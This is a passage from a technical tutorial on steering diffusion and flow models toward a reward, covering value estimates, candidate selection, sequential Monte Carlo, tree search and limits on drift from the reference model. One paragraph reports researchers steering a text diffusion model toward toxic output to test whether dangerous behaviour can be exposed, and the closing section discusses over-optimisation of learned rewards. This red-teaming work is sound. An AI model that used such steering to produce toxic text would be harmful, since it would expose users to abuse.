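This is hard to sample from because v can have any shape. A single denoising step is short, however, so over that distance a straight line with slope ∇v_t(x_t) approximates v well. The exponent then contains only a linear and a quadratic term, and completing the square turns it into

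−‖x_{t−1} − μ_pre − (σ_t²/α) · ∇v_t(x_t)‖² / (2σ_t²)

plus terms that do not depend on x_{t−1}. The result is again a Gaussian with variance σ_t², but its mean is now

μ_pre + (σ_t²/α) · ∇v_t(x_t)

The program computes the reference mean as usual, adds the shift, and adds fresh noise. For example, with σ_t = 0.1, α = 0.5 and a slope of 3, the shift is 0.06, which is 60% of the noise's standard deviation.

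The linear approximation ignores the curvature of v, which contributes an error of order σ_t²/α. More and shorter steps reduce this error, and the gradient form is exact in the continuous-time limit. The gradient form is less accurate with few steps or a low temperature. For example, the exact policy would reduce its variance around a peak in the value, while the gradient form always keeps the reference variance.

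Classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced for image models in 2021, is the special case for conditional generation in which the reward is log p(y | x_0) for a label y and α = 1. Averaging exp(r) over completions gives p(y | x_t), the probability that x_t will end as an output with that label. So v_t is log p(y | x_t), and the shift is σ_t² · ∇ log p(y | x_t). The value function is then a classifier for noisy inputs, which learns to predict labels from labelled examples with added noise. Training it requires no generated samples, because adding noise to real data produces the same pairs of x_t and x_0 as the reference model does, provided the model fits the data well.

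Gradient guidance has worked well for image restoration tasks such as filling in missing regions or sharpening a low-resolution picture. These tasks use a differentiable reward that measures how well the output agrees with the known pixels. With a docking score, the hard part is getting a value model with a reliable gradient.

### Three estimates of the value

Monte Carlo regression learns the value from examples. It runs the reference model many times and stores the intermediate states of each run with its final reward. It then trains a network by least squares to predict exp(r(x_0)/α) from x_t and t. The prediction that minimizes squared error is the average of exp(r(x_0)/α) given x_t, so a perfect fit would equal exp(v_t/α). In practice, limited data and network capacity cause errors, which are worst when the temperature α is low and a few high rewards dominate the average.

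Li and colleagues therefore recommend predicting r(x_0) itself. This avoids huge numbers but estimates the average reward, which is never higher than the soft value. The gap is roughly the variance of the reward divided by 2α. In the toy case from the first section, at α = 0.5, state B has an average reward of 0.55 and a soft value of 0.94. Steering with the average instead of the soft value lowers the probability of selecting B from 0.62 to 0.43, so the output with reward 2 appears 18 per cent of the time instead of 26 per cent.

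Soft Q-learning uses the soft Bellman equation to work backwards from the finished output. The reward is v_0, which supplies the training target for v_1, which supplies the target for v_2, and so on. The network learns to predict exp(v_{t−1}(x_{t−1})/α) from x_t. Each target includes randomness from only one denoising step rather than a whole completion. However, every target after the first is itself an estimate, so errors at low noise levels carry over to higher ones. Li and colleagues found Monte Carlo regression more stable.

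The posterior-mean approximation requires no training. The denoising network already provides a best guess of the finished output, x̂_0(x_t), and the reward of this guess serves as the value of x_t. A black-box reward can compute this value by scoring the guess. But the gradient form can't use this estimate with a black-box reward, because differentiating r(x̂_0(x_t)) requires differentiating r.

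The approximation fails when the possible completions differ from their average. Suppose x_t is equally likely to end as x_0 = +1 or x_0 = −1. The posterior mean is 0, which the model would never produce. If the reward is x², both completions have a reward of 1, so the true value is 1 at any temperature, but the estimate is 0. The next table gives the values for this reward and two others at α = 0.5.

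| Reward | Soft value | Average reward | Reward of the posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| x² | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 − x² | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the approximation would steer generation towards a state whose completions all receive zero reward. Uehara and colleagues point out in the 2024 tutorial that a larger sample does not reduce this error, because the error comes from replacing a distribution with a single point.

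The error shrinks as generation proceeds and the possible completions become more alike. Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, measured this with a 100-step model of a simple two-dimensional distribution. The guesses were accurate near the end of generation but essentially random at the highest noise levels. In discrete models, x̂_0 is a table of letter probabilities for each position, so if the scoring program accepts only real sequences, the table must first be converted into one.

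With more computation, we can get a better estimate by completing x_t several times with the reference model and taking α times the log of the average exp(r/α). *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) includes this option. Uehara and colleagues' 2025 tutorial describes a compromise that takes less computation, which is to run the reference model for k more steps and apply the posterior-mean approximation there, where it is more accurate.

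### Selecting one candidate at each step

The simplest derivative-free method is Li and colleagues' soft value-based decoding (SVDD). It repeats four operations until the output is finished.

1. Draw M candidates for x_{t−1} from the reference model's ordinary denoising step.
2. Estimate the value of each candidate.
3. Compute each candidate's weight, exp(v̂_{t−1}/α), and divide by the sum of the weights.
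4. Select one candidate at random with these probabilities, discard the others and continue from it.

Suppose three candidates have values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and α = 0.2. The weights are exp(1) = 2.7, exp(2.5) = 12.2 and exp(4.5) = 90.0, so the selection probabilities are about 0.03, 0.12 and 0.86. At α = 1 they would be 0.23, 0.31 and 0.46.

The weights leave out the reference model's probabilities because the candidates are already drawn from that model. If the sampler draws them from another distribution q instead, it must multiply each weight by p_pre/q. This correction allows the two kinds of guidance to be combined. For example, a rough differentiable approximation of a docking score can shift the candidates toward better scores, and the docking program can then select among them.

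With exact values, the selection approaches the soft-optimal policy as M grows. With few candidates, it stays closer to the reference model, since a good next state may not be among them. In the toy case, SVDD enters state B with probability 0.32 when M = 2 and 0.55 when M = 10, compared with 0.62 for the soft-optimal policy. But more candidates can't correct a wrong value estimate. With the average reward as the value, the probability approaches 0.43 rather than 0.62 as M grows.

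A discrete model can sometimes avoid the sampling error by evaluating every possible next state. If the denoising steps are small enough that at most one letter changes at a time, the number of possible next states is about the sequence length times the alphabet size. A 200-letter piece of DNA then needs roughly 800 value estimates per step, compared with 10 for SVDD at M = 10. A gradient-based shortcut estimates all 800 values from one derivative of the value model, but the first section's objection to gradients on discrete letters applies here too.

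Li and colleagues usually set α = 0, which means always selecting the candidate with the highest estimated value. Uehara and colleagues describe this as a beam search, a method that expands several options at each stage and keeps the best. The selection still takes later steps into account if the value estimate is good. But it no longer targets a tilted distribution with a known temperature, and M alone determines the strength of the steering. Li and colleagues recommend an M between 5 and 20, since the rewards level off beyond that.

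### Averaging the candidates

The same random draws can also estimate the shift that the gradient form needs. In the previous section, reward-weighted maximum likelihood trained the network to shift its mean by σ_t times the weighted average of the fresh noise z:

σ_t · E[exp(r(x_0)/α) · z] / E[exp(r(x_0)/α)]

Path-integral control, a method from control engineering, recalculates this shift for every x_t during generation. Uehara and colleagues derive the shift by differentiating the value function, but their printed formula has an incorrect extra factor of 1/α.

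Suppose the three candidates above lie on a line. Their noise values z are −1.0, 0.3 and 0.8, and their completions earn rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Their weighted average noise is about 0.70. With σ_t = 0.1, the program shifts the mean by 0.07 and then adds fresh noise, whereas SVDD would continue from one of the three candidates.

Uehara and colleagues doubt that this is feasible for diffusion models because their states contain too many numbers. With 10,000 numbers and 20 equally weighted draws, the average of the noise has a length of about 22 by chance alone. This random part would be much larger than a useful shift, since even a shift of length 1, in units of σ_t, adds half a nat of KL divergence in a single step. SVDD avoids this problem because every state it selects is a draw from the reference model's step.

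### Sequential Monte Carlo

SVDD steers each output independently. Sequential Monte Carlo instead generates N partial outputs side by side, called particles, and from time to time replaces poor ones with copies of good ones. Each particle starts with the weight exp(v̂_T(x_T)/α). After each denoising step from the reference model, the program multiplies the weight by

exp( [v̂_{t−1}(x_{t−1}) − v̂_t(x_t)] / α )

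It then calculates the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. This equals N when all the weights are equal and approaches one when a single particle has nearly all the weight. If the effective sample size drops below a threshold, the program resamples N particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and resets all the weights to one.

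The weights reflect the change in value, not its level. Take three particles with equal weights whose values move from 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, with α = 0.2. The factors are 0.37, 1.65 and 1.65, so the resampling probabilities are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. The particle at 0.9 has no advantage over the one at 0.5, because earlier weights already accounted for its higher previous value. The effective sample size is 2.4 out of 3, so a sampler that resamples only when this size falls below half the number of particles would not resample yet.

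Subtracting the old value makes the intermediate values cancel along each path, as they did in the derivation of the soft-optimal policy, leaving only exp(r(x_0)/α). Errors in the intermediate estimates cancel too, provided that the last step uses the true reward. Sequential Monte Carlo therefore approaches the tilted distribution as N grows, even if the value estimates are poor. SVDD has no such guarantee, because it normalises the weights separately at each step and an error in one step stays in the result.

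Li and colleagues see the ratio as a weakness because the program has to estimate both its numerator and its denominator, which can increase the error. Both points are valid, but they apply to different numbers of particles. The errors average out over thousands of particles, but when there are only four or eight, a poor early estimate can eliminate every particle that would have done well, and later weights can't restore them.

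Copying also reduces variety. As α approaches zero, one particle takes nearly all the weight and its copies fill the batch. When Li and colleagues optimised an aesthetic score for images of cats, most of those from sequential Monte Carlo with 60 particles looked similar, while SVDD with M = 20 produced more varied ones. The effective sample size does not measure this loss of variety, because sixty copies of one particle have equal weights and so count as sixty samples.

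In their 2025 tutorial, Uehara and colleagues prefer SVDD for maximising a reward at a low temperature. They consider the choice less clear at moderate temperatures, where sequential Monte Carlo benefits from moving computation away from unpromising particles.

A nested method combines the two. For each of N particles, the program generates M candidates and selects one, as in SVDD, then resamples among the N particles. Each particle's resampling weight should be the average of exp(v̂_{t−1}/α) over its candidates, divided by exp(v̂_t(x_t)/α). If the values are exact and M is large, this ratio is one for every particle, so resampling favours none of them. If the values are wrong, the ratio restores the cancellation that SVDD lacks. The version that Uehara and colleagues print omits the division, so a particle gains weight for the same high value at every step. This suits maximising a reward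 but overshoots the tilted distribution.

### SVDD on images, molecules and DNA

Li and colleagues tested SVDD with both of their value estimates, the learned average reward and the posterior mean. They used α = 0 throughout, with M = 20 for images and M = 10 for everything else. They compared SVDD with best-of-N, sequential Monte Carlo and gradient guidance. Best-of-N generates complete outputs and keeps the best one in every N, and they chose N to match SVDD's computing time. For each of the other two baselines, they used the best of several temperatures.

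The image model was Stable Diffusion 1.5, prompted with animal names. Its rewards were an aesthetic score and compressibility, measured by JPEG file size. The molecule rewards were the docking scores and chemical indices described in the first section. A discrete model generated 200-letter DNA enhancers, which increase gene activity, and 50-letter RNA segments that affect how much protein a cell makes. Neural networks predicted the rewards for both. The table gives the median reward for each method, and higher is better except for file size.

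| Reward | Reference model | Best-of-N | Gradient guidance | Sequential Monte Carlo | SVDD, learned value | SVDD, posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File size (kB) | 101.4 | 71.2 | 60.1 | 59.7 | 54.3 | 51.1 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.62 | 6.11 | 5.61 | 6.02 | 5.70 | 6.14 |
| Drug-likeness | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Ease of synthesis | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
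| Docking to PARP1 | 7.15 | 10.00 | 7.35 | 6.90 | 12.00 | 11.40 |
| Enhancer activity | 0.12 | 1.81 | 3.78 | 4.28 | 5.07 | 5.35 |
| RNA ribosome load | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.21 |

SVDD has the best median in every row, but its lead over best-of-N varies widely. For enhancers, it nearly triples best-of-N's median. For docking to the three other target proteins, the better version of SVDD beats best-of-N by 0.8 to 1.8 points. For drug-likeness and aesthetic score, the two methods are almost level, though SVDD with a learned value falls well below best-of-N on aesthetic score. Whether selecting during generation beats selecting at the end therefore depends on how well the value estimate works for the particular reward.

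The posterior mean roughly matched or outperformed the learned value on most tasks, despite its known bias. It evaluates the real reward directly, whereas the learned value depends on how well a network has fitted a limited sample. Docking to PARP1 was an exception, where the learned value did 0.6 points better.

Some of the baselines were at a disadvantage. In the molecule experiments, gradient guidance could not differentiate with respect to the bonds between atoms, which may explain why it barely improved on the reference model. The experiments measured only how high the rewards rose, not how closely any method matched a tilted distribution, and no laboratory checked the predicted DNA and RNA activity. Li and colleagues took no precautions against over-optimisation of the learned rewards.

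All 512 molecules sampled from the reference model were chemically valid, as were all 512 that SVDD had optimised for ease of synthesis. With SVDD, the share of distinct molecules fell from 100 to 94 per cent, while the share of stable ones rose from 29 to 48 per cent. One measure of how far the molecules' local structure differed from that of real molecules rose from 0.026 to 0.077, although another measure of distance improved slightly.

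### Feynman-Kac steering

Singhal and colleagues place these methods in a broader framework, Feynman-Kac steering, named after a formula for averages over weighted random paths. It allows any sequence of weighting factors, called potentials, as long as they multiply to exp(r(x_0)/α) along each complete path. Every such sequence leads to the tilted distribution when the number of particles is large, but with few particles the results depend on which potentials are used.

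The ratio in sequential Monte Carlo is called the "difference" potential. The "max" potential weights a particle by exp(r/α), where r is its highest estimated reward so far. This counts the same high reward at every resampling, and a final factor divides out the excess. That factor cannot restore particles that resampling has already eliminated, so with few particles the max potential favours high rewards more strongly than the target distribution requires. In Singhal and colleagues' image experiments, the max potential gave the best match to the prompts but less variety than the difference potential.

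Consecutive denoising steps change an image little, so Singhal and colleagues resampled at only five of the 100 steps. They steered four versions of Stable Diffusion with four particles, the max potential and α = 0.1. They computed the reward by applying ImageReward, a model of human preferences, to the posterior mean. They then scored the best of the four images with GenEval, a separate benchmark of how faithfully images follow their prompts.

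| Model | Unsteered | Best of 4 | Feynman-Kac steering, 4 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.441 | 0.546 | 0.549 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.448 | 0.524 | 0.546 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.510 | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.649 |

Most of the improvement comes from generating four images and choosing the best, which adds 8 to 11 percentage points. Resampling during generation adds another 0.3 to 2.2 points. Using the gradient of ImageReward to propose the denoising steps can also improve the candidates. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, this raised the GenEval score from 0.54 to 0.56 and the ImageReward score from 0.90 to 1.29, but took almost seven times as long.

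Intermediate selection matters more when the desired property is rare. To test whether the method could expose dangerous behaviour, Singhal and colleagues steered a diffusion model for text towards toxic language, which appears in 0.3 per cent of its ordinary samples. With eight particles and no gradients, the rate rose to 64.7 per cent. Generating eight independent samples and keeping the most toxic one would produce toxic text only about 2.4 per cent of the time.

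*Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025) adapts the method to flow-matching models. Resampling requires some randomness in the later steps, because a deterministic sampler would turn identical copies into identical outputs. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) updates the weights in continuous time as the particles move, so that the weighted particles follow a chosen target distribution at the end. The target can combine several models, and an optional term tilts it towards a reward.

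### Tree search

Sequential Monte Carlo and SVDD discard their intermediate evaluations once an output is finished. Diffusion Tree Sampling, a method from Jain and colleagues, keeps them in a tree whose nodes are partly denoised states and whose branches are denoising steps. It adapts Monte Carlo tree search, best known from programs that play board games, and repeats the following cycle.

1. Starting from the root, move from node to node, choosing each branch with probability proportional to exp(v̂/α), until reaching a node with room for another branch.
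2. Add a new branch by drawing a denoising step from the reference model.
3. Complete the output with the reference model, storing the whole path in the tree, and evaluate its reward.
4. Work back to the root, updating the value of each node on the path from the values of its branches with the soft Bellman equation.

The values come from the rewards of finished outputs rather than from posterior means. Rewards found late in generation improve decisions at high noise levels, where the posterior mean is least reliable. For bounded rewards, the samples approach the tilted distribution as the number of cycles grows.

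Early estimates can still be far off. Suppose the first two completions from state B in the toy case earn 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, its estimated value is 0.5 × log[(1 + 7.39)/2], or 0.72. If the third completion earns 2, the estimate rises to 1.52, well above the true 0.94, and only further visits bring it back down. Posterior means avoid this sampling error, but their own errors do not shrink with more visits.

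Jain and colleagues compared the method with existing ones at equal amounts of computation. When generating images of a given MNIST or CIFAR-10 class, it matched the best baseline's Fréchet inception distance with up to ten times less computation. A greedy variant, which searches for a single high-reward output, matched best-of-N on text-to-image generation and text completion with up to five times less computation. The stored values apply only to the reward and prompt that produced them, so a chemist who switches to another target protein has to build a new tree.

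## What keeps the outputs close to the reference model?

Both methods approximate the tilted distribution, so how far their outputs move from the reference model depends on the temperature α, which sets the target's distance from that model, and on the approximation error. Reward-weighted maximum likelihood minimizes KL(target ‖ model) and, in its exact form, trains only on completions sampled from the reference model. Value-weighted sampling keeps the reference model's weights frozen. These safeguards all have limits, and common shortcuts remove some of them.

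### The safeguards

A higher α keeps the target closer to the reference model, but it also limits the reward. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that if the reference model's rewards have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, a distribution that diverges from the reference model by D nats can raise the mean reward by at most √(2D) standard deviations. A gain of four standard deviations therefore requires a divergence of at least 8 nats, whichever method produces it.

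The exact form of reward-weighted maximum likelihood completes outputs with the reference model, which keeps the target fixed during training. Value-weighted sampling leaves the model's weights frozen, so steering towards one reward cannot damage its other abilities, and switching the steering off restores the reference model completely. A sampler that selects among candidates takes only steps that the reference model proposed. The gradient form does not guarantee this, because it moves the mean of each step. Shifting a Gaussian by a distance d adds d²/(2σ_t²) nats of KL divergence from the reference model, so the shift of 0.06 in the previous section, with σ_t = 0.1, adds 0.18 nats, and fifty such steps add 9 nats. If the value model's slope is badly wrong, these shifts can push the sample into states that the reference model almost never reaches.

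### Forward and reverse KL

Reward-weighted maximum likelihood minimises the forward divergence, KL(p_tilt ‖ q), where q is the model's distribution. A KL-penalised policy gradient minimises the reverse divergence, KL(q ‖ p_tilt). Uehara and colleagues point out in their 2024 tutorial that pre-training also uses the forward order. Both divergences are zero only when q equals p_tilt, so the order matters only when the model cannot fit the target perfectly.

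Suppose the target is an equal mix of two bell curves, centered at −4 and +4, each with standard deviation 1, and the model can only produce a single bell curve.

| Fitted curve | Forward KL, in nats | Reverse KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Wide: mean 0, standard deviation 4.1 | 0.72 | 2.10 |
| Narrow: mean 4, standard deviation 1 | 15.3 | 0.69 |

The forward divergence averages over the target's outputs, so it heavily penalises a model that misses one of the peaks. It favours the wide curve, which covers both peaks but also produces many outputs in the gap between them. The reverse divergence averages over the model's own outputs, so it penalises outputs in the gap, but the penalty for missing half the target is only about log 2, or 0.69 nats. Researchers call the forward divergence mode-covering and the reverse divergence mode-seeking.

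The contrast is less extreme for a diffusion model because its many denoising steps, each a narrow Gaussian, can together produce a distribution with several peaks. The forward order also can't preserve outputs that never appear in the training samples. In the three-output example from the first section, a batch of 100 reference samples has a 37 per cent chance of missing the best output, and a fit to such a batch would give that output no weight.

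### Why α = 0 is a special case

Uehara and colleagues call both methods "distribution-constrained" because neither is well defined at α = 0, where the training weight exp(r/α) and the guidance shift σ_t² · ∇v/α would both divide by zero. PPO and reward backpropagation only maximise the reward when α is zero. Uehara and colleagues consider the constraint an advantage when the reward is learned from data, but warn that it can make very high rewards harder to reach.

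A policy gradient with a KL penalty has the same target, so the label describes only what happens without a penalty, not a different objective. Methods with the same target can still differ in how close their outputs stay to the reference model. Uehara and colleagues note in their 2025 tutorial that errors in optimisation and function approximation keep fine-tuned models from reaching the target in practice.

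The label also doesn't fit every practical version. As α approaches zero, the tilted distribution approaches the reference model restricted to its highest-reward outputs. Soft value-based decoding (SVDD) is still well defined at α = 0, but its rule no longer weighs reward against distance from the reference model.

### Drift over repeated rounds

After k exact rounds of weighting on the model's own samples, the distribution is proportional to p_pre(x) · exp(k · r(x)/α). The table shows the effect in the three-output example, with α = 0.5 in every round.

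| Rounds | P(reward 0) | P(reward 1) | P(reward 2) | KL from reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.837 | 3.67 |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 0.022 | 0.978 | 4.45 |
| 5 | less than 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 | 4.60 |

After five rounds, the best output has 99.96 per cent of the probability, even though α stays fixed. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, that with positive weights and a unique best output, the distribution eventually collapses onto that output.

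The collapse can happen even when many outputs are almost equally good. Fan and colleagues trained a model of handwritten digits to produce only even numbers, using a classifier's probability of "even" minus its probability of "odd" as the reward. All clear even digits should score about 1. But with weights of exp(10r), a reward difference of 0.001 between two images multiplies the probability of the higher-scoring one relative to the other by 22,000 after 1,000 exact rounds. In their experiments, the model lost the variety of the digits when trained without a penalty.

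If the number of rounds K is known in advance, a temperature of K · α in each round gives the tilted distribution at α. Multiplying each weight by p_pre(x)/p_θ(x) also keeps the target fixed, but these probabilities take a lot of computation for flow models. A method by Su and colleagues, covered in a later section, slows the drift by only occasionally updating the model used to compute its training targets.

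### Penalising changes in velocity

Fan and colleagues instead add a penalty for leaving the reference model. They measure the departure with the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance that outputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike the KL divergence, it depends on how far apart outputs lie. Computing it directly is impractical, so they prove an upper bound for two flow models:

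W₂² ≤ exp(2L) · ∫ E‖v_θ(x_t, t) − v_ref(x_t, t)‖² dt

Here v_θ and v_ref are the velocities of the fine-tuned and reference models, and L limits how quickly the velocity can change from one point to a nearby one. The right-hand side needs only network outputs, so the training loss becomes

w · ‖v_θ − u‖² + λ · ‖v_θ − v_ref‖²

where u is the velocity of a training example and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The factor exp(2L) can be enormous (about 22,000 for L = 5), so a small penalty encourages closeness but may guarantee little about the actual distance.

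The best velocity at a given x_t is a weighted average:

v* = (w̄ · v_w + λ · v_ref) / (w̄ + λ)

Here w̄ is the average weight at x_t and v_w is the velocity that reward weighting alone would give. In the earlier example with weights 3 and 1, w̄ is 2 and v_w is 0.5. If the reference velocity is 0, a penalty with λ = 1 reduces the velocity to 0.33, and λ = 2 reduces it to 0.25.

Leaving the weights unnormalised is risky because they grow as the rewards improve, and a fixed λ then has less influence. In the three-output example, the average weight rises from 2.1 in the first round to 16.9 in the second. With λ = 1, the reference model's share of a velocity with average weight falls from 32 to 6 per cent.

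Fan and colleagues tested the penalty on the image model Stable Diffusion 3, including on the prompt "a cat in the sky". The reward was a CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its text. They measured diversity as the average distance between the images' CLIP representations. The methods RAFT and ReFT also train a model on its own samples.

| Method | CLIP score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
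| Reference model | 28.69 | 4.78 |
| Reward weighting | 33.63 | 3.47 |
| Reward weighting with penalty | 35.46 | 4.21 |
| RAFT | 29.30 | 2.05 |
| RAFT with penalty | 30.88 | 2.81 |
| ReFT | 29.32 | 3.26 |
| ReFT with penalty | 32.03 | 3.63 |

The penalty recovered a little over half of the diversity that reward weighting had lost, and it also raised the reward. A penalty would normally reduce the reward, as it did when Fan and colleagues trained a model of small images for compressibility. The reward may have risen here because a model stops finding better images if it collapses early. But each score averages only 64 samples, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

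According to Fan and colleagues' analysis, both the reward and the penalty accumulate over the rounds. The final distribution therefore depends on the number of rounds as well as on α and λ, so the penalty does not restore the original target.

### Penalising changes in the outputs

A velocity penalty constrains the route from noise to output. Passaro and colleagues object that two models can follow different routes and still produce the same distribution of outputs, in which case the penalty serves no purpose. When each noise level is weighted correctly, the penalty equals the KL divergence between paths, which is an upper bound on the divergence between outputs. Training methods often use other weights and artificially noised samples, which weakens this connection.

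The method keeps a velocity penalty and adds a second penalty, λ · R(q), where R measures how far the whole distribution of outputs q has moved or how much diversity it has lost. During training, the method converts R into an extra reward for each sample, equal to the rate at which R would fall if that sample became slightly more likely. It adds this extra reward to the sample's ordinary advantage, so it needs no gradient of either reward.

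One version uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares distances between samples. Apart from a constant, its extra reward for an output x is

average distance from x to the model's other outputs − average distance from x to reference outputs

Suppose the reference model produces 0 and 4 equally often, while the fine-tuned model produces 4 in 90 per cent of cases and 0 otherwise. An output of 0 is on average 3.6 away from the fine-tuned model's outputs and 2 away from the reference model's, so its extra reward is 3.6 − 2 = 1.6. For an output of 4, the extra reward is 0.4 − 2 = −1.6. The extra reward therefore favours the value that the fine-tuned model produces too rarely, and it is zero when the two distributions match.

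A second version compares the means and covariances of image features (the Fréchet distance), and a third rewards images that look different from the others according to the perceptual model DreamSim. Passaro and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two tasks, composing scenes as described (GenEval) and rendering text. They measured drift as the Fréchet distance from the reference model's images. Because drift usually increases as training continues, they compared the methods at the first checkpoint where each reached a score of 0.96. The baseline used only a velocity penalty, at the strength that gave the least drift among the runs that reached 0.96.

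| Method | GenEval drift | GenEval diversity | Text drift | Text diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 0.302 | – | 0.258 |
| Velocity penalty only | 120 | 0.174 | 137 | 0.192 |
| With maximum mean discrepancy | 111 | 0.196 | 125 | 0.197 |
| With Fréchet distance | 112 | 0.193 | 121 | 0.213 |
| With DreamSim diversity | 114 | 0.225 | 136 | 0.224 |

Strengthening the velocity penalty could not produce the same improvement on GenEval, because runs with stronger penalties never reached 0.96. The Fréchet version trains on a measure closely related to the one used to assess drift, so the result for maximum mean discrepancy is better evidence of reduced drift. The extra terms lengthened each training step by only 3 to 9 per cent. Even the most diverse GenEval model had a diversity score well below the reference model's 0.302, so the method limited the loss of diversity but did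 not prevent it.

### Taking the best candidate at every step

Value-weighted sampling can also drift a long way, even though its weights never change. The simplest case is best-of-n, which generates n complete outputs and keeps the best. Many papers give its KL divergence from the reference model as

log n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. If a model produces two outputs with equal probability, always choosing the better one gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The divergence can never exceed this amount, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when a batch is unlikely to contain the same output twice, and exact when the rewards are continuous and never tie.

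For n = 10, the formula gives 1.40 nats. In the three-output example, best-of-n has a true divergence of 0.90 nats and a mean reward of 0.75. The tilted distribution at α = 0.5 has a mean reward of 0.83 at almost the same divergence, 0.92 nats. Best-of-n is therefore slightly inefficient in this example, but it stays close to the reference model.

SVDD at α = 0 makes such a choice at every denoising step, and the divergences add up along the path. *CoDe* (2025) gives the resulting bound for M candidates and T steps:

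KL ≤ T · [log M − (M − 1)/M]

With M = 10 and T = 50, the bound is about 70 nats. With the settings from Li and colleagues' experiments, it is 102 nats for images and 180 for DNA.

These totals apply to whole paths. The finished outputs can have moved much less, since many different paths may lead to similar outputs. Li and colleagues' optimised molecules, for instance, all remained chemically valid. Still, the bound offers no useful guarantee of closeness, because the sampler selects by rank. If ten candidates have values that differ only in the fourth decimal place, the sampler still picks the highest and adds the full 1.40 nats to the total. With a positive temperature, such small differences would leave the choice almost random and add almost nothing.

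Selecting less often also reduces the bound. *CoDe* runs the reference model for a block of B steps before each selection, which divides the bound by B. With ten candidates, 50 steps and blocks of five steps, the bound falls from 70 to 14 nats. If one block covers all 50 steps, the method is ordinary best-of-n.

Random selection with probabilities proportional to exp(r/α) keeps the original target. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses this rule for complete outputs and bounds its distance from the tilted distribution:

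KL(p_tilt ‖ p_n) ≤ log(1 + C²/n)

Here p_n is the distribution of the selected output and C is the standard deviation of exp(r/α) under the reference model, divided by its mean. In the three-output example at α = 0.5, C² is about 7, so the bound is 0.53 nats for n = 10 and 0.07 for n = 100. Increasing n therefore brings p_n closer to a fixed target, whereas ordinary best-of-n moves further from the reference model until it selects only the best outputs.

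### Bias from the initial noise

A sampler can follow the soft-optimal policy at every step and still miss the tilted distribution if it draws the initial noise x_T in the ordinary way. The derivation in the first section reweighted that draw by exp(v_T(x_T)/α). Without this reweighting, the joint distribution of noise and output is

p_pre(x_T, x_0) · exp( [r(x_0) − v_T(x_T)] / α )

The extra term −v_T(x_T) cancels the advantage of promising initial noise. Suppose states A and B from the earlier two-step example are initial noise values with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A always leads to reward 0, so steering can improve only the outputs from B. The three outputs then have probabilities of 0.815, 0.101 and 0.083, instead of the tilted distribution's 0.426, 0.315 and 0.259, and the mean reward is 0.27 instead of 0.83.

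*Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) calls this the initial value function bias. The bias is most severe for a sampler that adds no noise after the start, because x_T then determines x_0 and the step-by-step objective leaves nothing to improve. One remedy is to learn a new distribution for the initial noise, but this requires another model.

Their own remedy is to add so much noise early in generation that x_0 no longer depends on x_T. They call such a process memoryless. Every x_T then has the same value, so the unwanted term is a constant and disappears when the probabilities are normalised. The original diffusion sampler from Ho and colleagues is very nearly memoryless, but flow models and the deterministic diffusion sampler DDIM are not.

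For a flow model on the straight path from data at t = 0 to noise at t = 1, the memoryless noise strength is

σ(t) = √(2t / (1 − t))

*Physics-Constrained Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Models for Generation and Inverse Problems* (2025) gives this formula with time running in the opposite direction. The noise strength σ(t) is 4.2 at t = 0.9, 1.4 at t = 0.5 and 0.5 at t = 0.1. A step of length h adds noise with standard deviation σ(t) · √h, and a matching change to the velocity preserves the reference model's distribution at each noise level. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) points out that this schedule also makes the whole generation path match the noising process in reverse.

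The noise is necessary only during fine-tuning. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that a model trained with this schedule can afterwards generate the tilted distribution with any amount of noise, including none. *Physics-Constrained Fine-Tuning* shows that multiplying σ² by a constant between 0 and 1 also leaves the process memoryless, but the guarantee that the noise can be changed after training applies only to the unscaled schedule.

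The formula goes to infinity at t = 1, which causes numerical problems. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) recommends capping the noise near the start and taking smaller steps. It also warns that this much early noise can make training explore very noisy states and learn less from the reward.

Adjoint matching uses reward gradients, but the bias can also affect black-box methods. SVDD has this bias if the sampler is not memoryless, because it never selects among initial noise values. Sequential Monte Carlo avoids the bias by weighting its initial particles. Reward-weighted maximum likelihood on finished outputs also avoids it, because it weights each output x_0 regardless of which noise produced that output.

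### When the reward is wrong

Over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising while the quality it should measure stalls or falls. Learned rewards are especially vulnerable because they can be unreliable outside their training data. For example, a reward model trained on a few thousand measured proteins may be accurate for similar proteins and badly wrong for others. Steering favours outputs with high scores, including those whose scores are overestimates. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues add that neural reward models have adversarial examples, inputs that score highly because of meaningless artefacts.

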